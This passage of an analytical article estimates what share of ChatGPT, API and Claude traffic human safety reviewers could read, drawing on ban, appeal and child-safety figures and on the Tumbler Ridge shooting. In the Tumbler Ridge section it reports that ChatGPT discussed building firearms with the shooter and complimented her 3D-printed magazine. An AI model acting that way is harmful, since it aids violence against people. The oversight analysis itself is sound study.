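The formula also treats reviewers as interchangeable, but a reviewer who knows only English can't read a chat in Arabic. OpenAI says more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The language mix doesn't reduce the total a team can read, because every reviewer has more than enough material in their own language. But if 36 people were at work over three shifts, only about 12 would be on duty at any time, and many languages would have no reader. In 2020 Facebook's moderators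 understood more than 50 of the 100-plus languages on the platform and used translation software for the rest.

### Which assumption matters most?

The next table varies the number of reviewers at work and the time they spend on each exchange. It still assumes six hours of reading per reviewer and 2.5 billion messages a day. Dividing each percentage by 1.8 gives the share for the late-2026 traffic estimate.

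| Reviewers at work | 5 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 300 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017% (1 in 5,800) | 0.0029% (1 in 35,000) | 0.00029% (1 in 350,000) |
| 1,000 | 0.17% (1 in 580) | 0.029% (1 in 3,500) | 0.0029% (1 in 35,000) |
| 10,000 | 1.7% (1 in 58) | 0.29% (1 in 350) | 0.029% (1 in 3,500) |

At normal reading speed, a reviewer can read about 20 words in five seconds. That is enough to see that someone wants a recipe, but not to check the answer. Assessing a flagged case takes closer to five minutes. Even 10,000 people spending five seconds on each message would leave more than 98% of the messages unread.

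For ordinary chat, a reliable count of reviewers would narrow the result more than any other figure. The low and high assumptions for the number of reviewers at OpenAI differ by a factor of 20. The evidence on moderators supports roughly 15 to 60 seconds for a short item, a factor of four. Estimates of today's traffic range from about 4.5 billion to 7 billion messages a day, and a reviewer's daily reading time is very unlikely to be below five hours or above seven.

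For agents, the review time per item could matter more. A reviewer might need over an hour to work out what a coding agent did in one task, hundreds of times as long as a short question would take.

Better tools can save reviewers some time. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Metrics for Content Moderation* recommends highlighting keywords in long paragraphs, offering fewer options and adding keyboard shortcuts. Highlighting probably helps most with long texts, but the reviewer then depends on software to find the important passage.

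### Whole conversations and whole users

A single message often doesn't reveal what the person intends. "How much would be too much?" could come from a worried parent or from someone planning a poisoning. Even to sort messages by topic, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software that took in part of the preceding conversation.

OpenAI doesn't announce how many conversations people have. If the average conversation had three exchanges, 2.5 billion messages would make about 833 million conversations a day. At 90 seconds per conversation, a reviewer could read 240 a day, so 1,000 reviewers could read 240,000, which is again 0.029% of the total. The share stays the same because longer conversations reduce the total and the number each reviewer can read by the same factor.

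The share falls if reviewers also need time to think about each conversation and write it up. With one extra minute per conversation, a reviewer would finish 144 a day, and 1,000 reviewers would cover 1 in 5,800 conversations. At 30 seconds per exchange, a conversation with 100 exchanges takes 50 minutes to read.

In July 2025 the average user sent about 26 messages a week, which would take 13 minutes to read with the replies. A thousand reviewers at work every day would have a total of 42,000 hours a week for reading. In that time they could read either all of the week's exchanges from about 194,000 people (1 in 3,600 users) or one exchange from each of 5 million people (1 in 140).

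Reading all of one person's chats from a week might reveal a plan that developed over several days. Reading one exchange from each of 5 million people would turn up mostly homework and emails, and a reviewer who found something odd would have to read the rest of the chat, which would use up the time saved by reading only one exchange.

Over a year, even a small team would read at least one message from quite a few users. If 1,000 reviewers picked messages at random from 2.5 billion a day, someone who sent 26 a week would have about a one-in-three chance of being one of those users. With 143 reviewers at work and 4.5 billion messages a day, the chance would be about 3%.

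Reading back through one account also takes a long time. Six months of average use comes to 676 messages, which would take one reviewer 5.6 hours to read, nearly a full working day. A heavy user's messages would take far longer. A team that needs to know a suspect's history can therefore investigate only a few accounts, even if it has every message on file.

### OpenAI's API

OpenAI doesn't announce the number of API requests, so the calculation for the API has to start from tokens. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 6 billion tokens per minute, which is 8.64 trillion a day, or about 6.5 trillion words. A person who reads 240 words per minute for six hours a day reads 86,400 words, so reading everything would take 75 million people. At the 15 billion tokens per minute that OpenAI reported in March 2026, it would take about 190 million.

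Agents resend so much text that these numbers are much higher than the amount of distinct text to read. In the earlier coding example, reading every repetition would take 27 hours, or four and a half working days, while reading the text without repetitions would take only about 77 minutes.

If 95% of API tokens were repeats, as in that example, reading the rest of the March 2026 traffic would take about 9.4 million people, or 5 million if they skimmed at the speed assumed for ChatGPT. Reading the estimated 4.5 billion daily ChatGPT messages would take a similar number, 6.25 million. The API might then carry about as much unrepeated text as the chatbot, even though the token total makes it look far larger.

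But the 95% is a guess, and probably too high for the API as a whole. If only half the tokens were repeats, reading the rest at normal speed would take 94 million people. Much of the text is also code, which is usually slower to read than prose. And OpenAI's staff can't open requests the company doesn't store.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month covers much more than Gemini chats, so it can't provide a useful estimate of the share people could read. Reading all of it would take about 376 million people.

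Barclays analyst Ross Sandler estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's consumer products used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. If the same ratio applied to messages, Gemini would have received fewer than 1.25 billion a day, and 1,000 reviewers could have read at least 1 in 1,700. These figures are too weak to rely on, because Sandler inferred the ratio and a typical Gemini exchange may be longer or shorter than one on ChatGPT. For a reliable estimate, Google would have to publish the number of Gemini messages and the number of people who review them for safety.

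Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. Adding about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025 brings the twelve-month revenue to roughly $35 billion, which implies that Anthropic has around 5,300 employees. If they all read chats for a day, they could get through 3.8 million exchanges, but without a message total, it is impossible to calculate what share of Claude's traffic that would be.

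Revenue isn't enough to estimate the missing total. Most revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, but the average price they pay is unknown. At $1 per million tokens, $33 billion would buy 33,000 trillion tokens; at $10, it would buy 3,300 trillion. Subscriptions make the estimate harder still, because customers pay the same fee however much they use.

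In the prospectus, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms. According to Mint, this probably includes other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers.

The lower figure implies $1.65 billion of use in nine months. Even if tokens cost $10 per million and 95% of the text is repeated, reading it would take about 260,000 people. The price and the repetition rate are assumptions, but the result is so large that Anthropic's staff almost certainly could not read all the traffic from these customers, even if software identified every one of them.

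### What would it cost to read 1%?

One percent of 2.5 billion daily messages is 25 million. Reading them would take about 34,700 people on duty each day, or a staff of about 48,600 if each person works five days a week. The cost depends mainly on where they work and what kind of reader the company wants.

Contract moderators in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year, according to the journalist Casey Newton. Gray's starting wage in Dublin was about $14 an hour, which is nearly the same annual pay for full-time work. The Bogotá moderator's base pay was 1.2 million pesos a month, or about $3,200 a year at an assumed 4,500 pesos to the dollar. These figures are several years old, and current wages are probably higher.

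For comparison, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, or $24 billion a year at that rate.

| Pay level | Pay per person per year | Yearly wages for reading 1% | Share of $24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok moderator, Bogotá | about $3,200 | $0.16 billion | 0.6% |
| Facebook moderator, Phoenix | $28,800 | $1.4 billion | 6% |
| OpenAI's quality raters, at $50 an hour | $100,000 | $4.9 billion | 20% |
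| OpenAI's response analysts, lowest salary | $189,000 | $9.2 billion | 38% |

Offices, managers, training and counselling would add to these wage bills. If they doubled the Phoenix figure, reading 1% of the traffic would cost $2.8 billion a year, or about 12% of revenue. At the traffic estimated for late 2026, the wage bills would all be 1.8 times as high, although OpenAI's revenue has presumably risen too. Enterprise customers account for more than 40% of revenue, so reviewing consumer chats would cost a larger share of consumer revenue.

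OpenAI could probably pay people contractors' wages to read 1% of ChatGPT's messages, but it would struggle to find enough of them. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram had 15,000 moderators, YouTube and Google's other products about 10,000, and Twitter about 1,500. Reading 1% of the messages would take nearly twice as many people as all of these combined.

Keeping reviewers would be hard too. Gray lasted nine months, and Sean Burke, another Dublin moderator Barrett interviewed, lasted about a year. Both lost their jobs for allegedly missing accuracy standards. If the average reviewer stayed a year, OpenAI's contractors would have to hire more than 900 people a week just to replace those who left. Randomly chosen chats would be far less disturbing than the videos Gray and Burke watched, so people might stay longer.

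Reading 0.1% of the traffic would take about 4,900 people and cost $140 million a year in Phoenix wages, or 0.6% of OpenAI's revenue, so neither money nor hiring would be a serious obstacle. Both would be serious obstacles at 10%, which would take 486,000 people and $14 billion a year. Reading everything would cost $140 billion a year, nearly six times OpenAI's revenue.

Users might object to having their messages read before the company ran out of money or applicants to hire more reviewers. If reviewers read 1% of messages at random, they would read one from the average user about every four weeks. Hardly any of those messages would involve a threat or a crime.

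## Has the share fallen since 2023?

The share of traffic that people can review has probably fallen since 2023, at least for ChatGPT, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much. No major developer seems to have published its number of safety reviewers for even one year, so outsiders can't compare staffing with the growth in traffic. They can still calculate how fast a team would have had to grow to keep up, and look at the counts of bans, appeals and child-safety reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since 2024.

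### What it would take to keep up

ChatGPT's weekly users grew 12-fold between November 2023 and September 2026. If reviewers read no faster than before, OpenAI needs 12 times as many of them to cover the same share of users. It needs even more to cover the same share of messages, because the average user also sends more. OpenAI gave no message total for 2023, but if its 100 million users each sent 16 to 21 messages a week, the range estimated earlier for June 2024, they sent 230 to 300 million a day. The estimate for late 2026 is 4.5 billion a day, 15 to 20 times as many.

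The review team could have stayed the same size since 2023, grown in step with the whole company, or grown in step with users. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, according to press reports. If its headcount rose steadily from the 4,500 reported in March 2026 to the 8,000 planned for the end of that year, it had roughly 6,800 employees at the end of September. A review team that grew in step with the company would therefore be nearly nine times its 2023 size.

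The last two columns show how much of the 2023 share would be left, so 100% means no change.

| If the number of reviewers | Growth in reviewers | Share of users covered | Share of messages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| stayed the same | 1× | 8% | 5% to 7% |
| grew with the company | about 8.9× | 74% | 45% to 59% |
| grew with users | 12× | 100% | 61% to 80% |

The company grew almost as fast as its user base, according to these numbers. Most of the planned hires were for other work, though, so the number of reviewers on the payroll probably grew more slowly than the company did. Vendors could have made up the difference.

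OpenAI's review team could plausibly have stayed the same size since 2023 only if it is small. Excluding vendors, 50 reviewers would have been about 6% of OpenAI's staff in 2023, 200 would have been a quarter, and 1,000 would have exceeded the entire staff. So if OpenAI has a large review team today, it must have built most of it since 2023, and the share of traffic it can review has fallen less than it would have with a team of constant size.

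The share of messages that people could review was already tiny in 2023. If the company had 200 reviewers in both years, they could have read between 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 2,900 messages in late 2023, compared with 1 in 44,000 today. If the team instead grew in proportion to the company and reached 200 this year, it had about 22 people in 2023 and could have read between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 26,000. Reading 1 in 1,000 messages in late 2023 would have taken more than 400 reviewers, at a company of 770 people.

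Whether the share has fallen is less certain for OpenAI's API. Token volume grew 20-fold in the two years to October 2025, and had grown 50-fold by March 2026. OpenAI's total staff had grown about 5.8-fold by then, so a review team that grew at the same rate could read only 12% of the share of tokens that it could in 2023. Repeated text might reverse this. If no tokens were repeats in 2023 and 95% were in 2026, new text grew only 2.5-fold, and the same team could read more than twice the earlier share of it. Both assumptions are extreme. If half of the tokens in 2026 were repeats, new text grew 25-fold, so a fall is much more likely.

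There is no series of user numbers for Anthropic, but its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. If traffic grew as fast, a team of 80 reviewers today would cover the same share of it as about one reviewer did in late 2024. The amount of text that someone would have to read probably grew less than revenue, because so much of the growth came from agents. If it grew a fifth as much, about 17-fold, 80 reviewers today would match about five in late 2024. Anthropic received enough appeals in that half-year to keep five people busy at ten minutes per appeal, with no time left to read flagged chats. Its share has very likely fallen too, unless its team is now much larger than 80.

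### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, lists how many accounts the company bans in each half-year. The oldest count, from Anthropic (2025), is for the second half of 2024. The counts for the two halves of 2025 are from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), and the count for the first half of 2026 is from Anthropic (2026). I calculated the percentages.

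| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

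Anthropic's account bans fell in early 2025, doubled in the next half-year and then rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day in the first half of 2026.

Suppose a person made each of these decisions, spending one minute on a ban and ten on an appeal, and worked on them for six hours a day. The work would have taken this many people on duty every day:

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
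| July to December 2024 | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| January to June 2025 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| July to December 2025 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| January to June 2026 | 175 | 61 | 236 |

Under the middle assumption that Anthropic has 80 reviewers, 57 are at work on an average day. Until the end of 2025, a team of that size could have made every ban decision by hand and handled the appeals. In 2026, neither that team nor the 214 people at work under the high assumption of 300 reviewers could do so.

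One minute is enough to confirm that a message is spam, but not to read a long conversation and decide whether the user meant what they wrote. At five minutes per ban, the 2026 total would have required 875 people a day for bans alone. Anthropic has around 5,300 employees, by the earlier estimate from its revenue, and it is hard to believe that a sixth of them worked on bans that spring.

So software probably closed most of these accounts without anyone reading what their owners had written. This fits Anthropic's DSA overview, in which the company attributes both detection and enforcement to its classifiers, although it doesn't say whether a person confirms a ban.

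A small staff could also reach 11.4 million bans if one person can find a network of fake accounts and close all of them with a single decision. If the average decision covered 100 accounts, 11.4 million bans would take 114,000 decisions, or 630 a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 18 people. The ban count therefore shows that people did not examine the accounts one at a time, but not how much of the judgement Anthropic has handed to software.

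### What kind of accounts were they?

Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason, so we can learn little from the jump about how much dangerous use there was. In the pages from 2025, Anthropic described bans for breaking its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. In the January 2026 edition, it also included bans for breaking its consumer and commercial terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Someone who uses Claude for homework help in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it could be banned under the regions policy.

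The longer list of reasons cannot explain the jump by itself. The list first appeared with the figures for late 2025, when bans only doubled, and the large rise came six months later, when the wording was unchanged. Anthropic may have enforced the regional rule more strictly in 2026, or faced a wave of automatically created accounts.

The number of bans suggests that many of the accounts were disposable. Anthropic reported about 40 million customers in the autumn of 2026, and in six months it had banned accounts equal to more than a quarter of that number. The comparison is loose because "customers" may leave out people who use Claude for free, but the company probably couldn't have lost that many ordinary users and kept growing as it did.

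The appeal rate is evidence against a surge in fake accounts. Someone who runs thousands of them has little reason to contest each ban, so a surge should have lowered the rate, but it stayed at about 3.5%. Either the new bans affected a similar mix of people as before, or the fake accounts came with a group of real users who appealed unusually often, as people in unsupported regions might.

Successful appeals also rose. Anthropic reversed about 9 bans a day in late 2025 and 232 a day in early 2026. At the earlier success rate, it would have reversed about 13,000 bans in that second half-year instead of 42,000. Faster, more automated enforcement may well have led to more mistakes, which is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic could also have become more generous with appeals or better at checking them. Some reversals may also have returned stolen accounts to their owners after bans that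 stopped real abuse by the thieves.

If each reversal corrected a wrongful ban, at least 42,000 bans were wrongful. The figure is a minimum because some people banned by mistake open another account or move to a competitor instead of appealing. Applying the 10.6% to all 11.4 million bans would give 1.2 million wrongful ones, which is almost certainly too high because innocent people are more likely to appeal than spammers are.

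Anthropic also doesn't say that a person reads each appeal, only that banned users can "request a review of our decision". The work would take the 61 people in the table if people did all of it. A model that first filtered out the hopeless appeals could reduce that number considerably.

### Which decisions OpenAI leaves to people

OpenAI's fullest description of who makes its enforcement decisions is in its first DSA report, which covers 17 February to 31 December 2024. When classifiers identified a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI removed it temporarily and a human moderator decided whether it was illegal. Violations for which a user could lose their account were "typically a result of manual review by human agents". People also handled appeals, and raters periodically checked the classifiers' output.

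Software played a smaller part. It recorded each account's violations, sent warnings, and could disable a service or close the account after repeated misuse. It could also remove custom versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's public catalogue without human approval. So even in 2024, software could close an account on its own, but a person had usually issued the strikes that led to the closure.

OpenAI's later descriptions are vaguer and include a smaller role for people. In the cover letter to its 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that human oversight "supplemented" automated systems. On its moderation page, as updated in May 2026, OpenAI lists reasoning models among its detection tools. It also writes that it "may reassess" a decision after an appeal, whereas in 2024 a human agent reviewed appeals.

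The wording could have changed because software took over decisions from people, or because lawyers rewrote the text to promise less. The 2025 letter also leaves the details to spreadsheets, so its brevity is weak evidence. The change in wording makes it only somewhat less likely that reviewers kept pace with users.

OpenAI told WIRED in late 2025 that it had invested toward the end of 2024 to increase its capacity to review and act on reports and keep up with the growth in users. If the money went to people, the team grew, but OpenAI gave no number, and "capacity" can also mean better software. Consumer messages rose 5.8-fold between June 2024 and June 2025, so even if OpenAI doubled its team in that period, the share it could read fell to about a third of what it had been.

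A small test from September 2025 is weak evidence that at least one queue was getting little attention. Researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old in Ireland and used OpenAI's form to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*. They received one reply within two weeks, and it didn't identify which report it was about. The test covered very few reports, the centre campaigns against how technology companies handle harmful content, and OpenAI may have read reports that it did not answer.

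### OpenAI's child-safety reports

US law requires American companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI's figures for the first half of each year allow a comparison over two years. The 2024 figures come from a letter by OpenAI on the website of US senator Jeanne Shaheen, the 2025 figures from a half-yearly OpenAI report, and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

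| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose 79-fold in the first year, but this overstates the change because OpenAI went from several files per report to about one. The number of files rose 23-fold, still four times the growth in messages over roughly the same year, so OpenAI must have been finding more files to report per message.

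Wider scanning is one likely reason. In the 2024 letter, OpenAI said it checked images that users tried to upload to its "image tools". By the end of that year it was scanning every image and video uploaded to its consumer services. ChatGPT also gained more features that accept images, which gave people more ways to upload illegal ones.

The number of files rose 1.7-fold in the second year, close to the 1.8-fold growth in weekly users between March 2025 and February 2026. On this one task, OpenAI's detection and review together appear to have kept pace with its user base once the larger system was running.

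Report counts are an unreliable measure of work, though. OpenAI may report the same file several times if it turns up in different accounts, and it sends supplementary reports on the worst cases. The law also changed in 2024, when the REPORT Act made companies report online enticement and child sex trafficking. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes part of the national rise in both kinds of report to the act. In 2025, Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports about material it had detected in training data, and NCMEC could not use them to identify an offender or a victim. A company can evidently produce a very large number of reports with little human attention to each.

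OpenAI reported about 700 files a day in the first half of 2026. The number of images its moderators viewed to find them depends on the classifier's precision, which OpenAI has not published. If one in ten flagged images was abusive, and people viewed every flagged image, as the 2024 account implies, they viewed about 7,000 a day. At a minute each, that takes 19 people on duty.

Matching known images needs much less human work, because someone has already judged them. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before they add its digital fingerprint to the list they share with companies. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matches with known material. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that found new material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers. Together, these last two groups came to about 12 reports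 a day. (Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.) Anthropic's total was 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, but because most of the 2026 reports came from matches, the rise need not have required many more people.

OpenAI's latest change, a new image classifier introduced on 16 November 2026, further reduces how much people need to review. In early tests it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) gives the same result but describes the tests as ones with partners, while Business Standard describes them as internal evaluations. No outside group seems to have confirmed the figure.

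If it holds up in normal use, the moderators in the example would view about 3,600 images a day instead of 7,000, and 10 people could do the work of 19. The share of uploaded images that a person looks at would fall by almost half, but moderators would still find roughly the same number of abusive images.

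## Does a small share matter if software chooses what people see?

Reading one message in several thousand can be plenty or nearly useless, depending on why staff read. A small random sample works well for estimating how common a problem is, but very badly for finding particular users who are dangerous or in danger. When staff judge cases that a classifier has already flagged, the share of all traffic they read hardly matters, because the result depends on how often the classifier is wrong.

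### Estimating how common a problem is

A random sample of a given size is about as informative for a huge service as for a small one. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen messages and find that 100 break a certain rule, the true share is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, whether the service handles 2.5 million messages a day or 2.5 billion. At 720 exchanges per reviewer per day, 14 people can do the reading in one day. ChatGPT's growth since 2023 has therefore not made this kind of review less effective.

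Rare problems are harder to measure because the 10,000 messages may include no violations even when the problem exists. If a share p of all messages breaks the rule, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains none of them is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. So after a clean sample, staff can say with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 0.03%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that could still be about 750,000 violations a day.

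The estimate also covers only the traffic that staff can open, so it leaves out customers with zero data retention.

### Looking for rare cases at random

Suppose that one message in a million reveals a plan to hurt someone. This rate is invented, but it would mean 2,500 such messages among 2.5 billion a day. A thousand reviewers reading 720,000 random messages a day would find an average of 0.72 of them daily, and on about half of all days they would find none. Ten times as many reviewers would find about seven of the 2,500 each day.

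Reading messages at random is more useful for noticing a kind of misuse that nobody has built a classifier for, provided it is common enough. Under the middle assumption for OpenAI, the 143 reviewers at work would together see a new scam about ten times a day if it accounted for one message in 10,000.

### Judging what a classifier flags

Suppose a classifier checks every message and catches all 2,500 dangerous ones, but also flags some harmless messages by mistake. The table shows the results at different false-alarm rates, meaning the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged. The last two columns give the number of reviewers needed on duty each day, assuming 30 seconds for a quick read and five minutes for assessing a case, respectively.

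| False-alarm rate | False flags per day | Precision | Reviewers at 30 seconds per flag | Reviewers at 5 minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 0.1% | about 3,500 | about 34,800 |
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 1% | about 350 | about 3,500 |
| 0.001% | 25,000 | 9% | 38 | about 380 |
| 0.0001% | 2,500 | 50% | 7 | 69 |

A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% correctly clears 99.9% of harmless messages, but only one in a thousand of its flags would be real. Cutting that rate to 0.001% reduces the review work about ninety-fold, which no company could match by hiring. Even then, ten of every eleven flags are wrong, and assessing all the flags properly takes more people than OpenAI has under the middle staffing assumption.

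These flags cover one kind of danger. A company also needs people to check flags for fraud, child abuse and everything else it prohibits. But several flags may come from the same chat, and one person can judge them together.

The example optimistically assumes that the classifier misses nothing. Developers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the software flags a message, but it then misses more real cases. If cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.001% to 0.0001% meant missing half the dangerous messages, reviewers would have 3,750 flags a day instead of 27,500, but they would never see 1,250 dangerous messages a day. OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

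A shortage of reviewers may therefore not show up as a backlog. A company with too few reviewers can raise the threshold for flagging until they can keep up with the queue, so figures on how quickly they handle flags would not reveal the shortage.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Zuckerberg conceded that Facebook's moderators got roughly one decision in ten wrong. If reviewers wrongly dismissed real cases at that rate, they would let through 250 of the 2,500 dangerous messages every day, even if the classifier flagged every one.

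### How large a real queue could be

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI gave only the percentages, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million messages a day.

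If a reviewer spent five minutes a week on each of those 1.2 million people, OpenAI would need about 2,400 reviewers on duty every day. That is more than three times the number who would be at work on a given day under the high assumption of 1,000 safety reviewers. Five minutes a week would also be a superficial check for someone who might be suicidal.

OpenAI counted two other groups in the same way. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, but without that overlap the three would total about 3 million people a week.

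OpenAI acknowledges that all these numbers are uncertain, because small differences in measurement can greatly change a small percentage. If the software wrongly counted 0.02% of all messages as suicidal, the true share would be 0.03% instead of 0.05%, and the daily total would fall by half a million.

OpenAI does not have to send all these conversations to people. Most of these users get their first response from the model, which OpenAI trains to point them to crisis lines. In August 2025 the company wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI estimates that its October update cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If that is right, the update changed more conversations in a day than a review team could read in a year. But nobody learns from a better reply that a particular person is in danger, and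 somebody still has to decide about the cases in which the company might contact a parent or the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows what can go wrong after software has found the right person. OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, and about a dozen employees discussed it. Some thought the scenarios of gun violence might point to a real threat and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays The Wall Street Journal's reporting.

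The managers decided not to tell the police because OpenAI had not found a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its threshold for a referral. OpenAI closed the account for what it called the "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

OpenAI says it also considers users' privacy and the distress that an unjustified police visit can cause them and their families. The local police had information that OpenAI's staff presumably lacked. 444.hu's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian account of the Journal's story, reports that the police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

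The user opened a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based on a reporter's review of material from the chat history, describes repeated conversations about building and using firearms between June 2025 and February 2026. The user also discussed explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. In September she uploaded a photo of an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed, and ChatGPT complimented her on it. Since OpenAI had closed the first account in June, most of these conversations must have taken place on the second one.

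On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded about two dozen other people, and killed herself. OpenAI found the second account after the shooter's name became public.

OpenAI described its policy changes in its letter to the Canadian minister on 26 February. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. A user no longer has to mention the target, the means and the timing of an attack for the company to consider it imminent. OpenAI wrote that under the new rules it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. It promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

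The minister, Evan Solomon, responded that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying this out, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

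Later changes rely more on software. In the autumn OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI can temporarily suspend the account, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, an article on the French technology site Developpez. ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even when the question "appears harmless", a phrase quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

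### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. The plaintiffs in the September complaints allege that the global affairs team overruled investigators. They allege part of this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators report to him and that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, had no part in the original decision.

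British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post based on The Guardian's reporting. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked a court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents.

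On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, which OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep sealed. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as for advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should show what a reviewer would have seen on the second account, but they may not show whether OpenAI's software flagged any of it, because that information would be in the company's internal records.

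### Would more reviewers have helped?

More reviewers would probably not have changed what happened in June 2025. The company had enough people working on the case, and the decision depended on its threshold and how managers applied it. To fix the problem, the company brought in experts and loosened the criteria, which doesn't require a larger team to read ordinary flags.

OpenAI did not say in its letter whether software flagged the conversations on the second account. If it did and nobody read them in time, more reviewers could have changed the outcome. If it did not, extra reviewers would have had no flagged conversations to read, and reading at random would almost certainly have missed them. If the user sent 100 messages about violence from that account, a thousand people reading at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing even one.

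A third possibility is that the software scored the conversations fairly high, but not high enough to flag them. OpenAI's promise to reassess its thresholds makes this worth considering. A lower threshold would have sent reviewers many more harmless chats, so OpenAI would have needed more reviewers to use it.

Extra staff time might also have helped after the ban. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that when it bans someone, it may close the person's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones. An investigator could also have searched by hand for a new account. Searching for an hour a month from the ban to the shooting would have taken one working day in total, which is little for a case that had already occupied a dozen people. The search might still have failed if the user had changed her details, and OpenAI could not search this way for every banned account.

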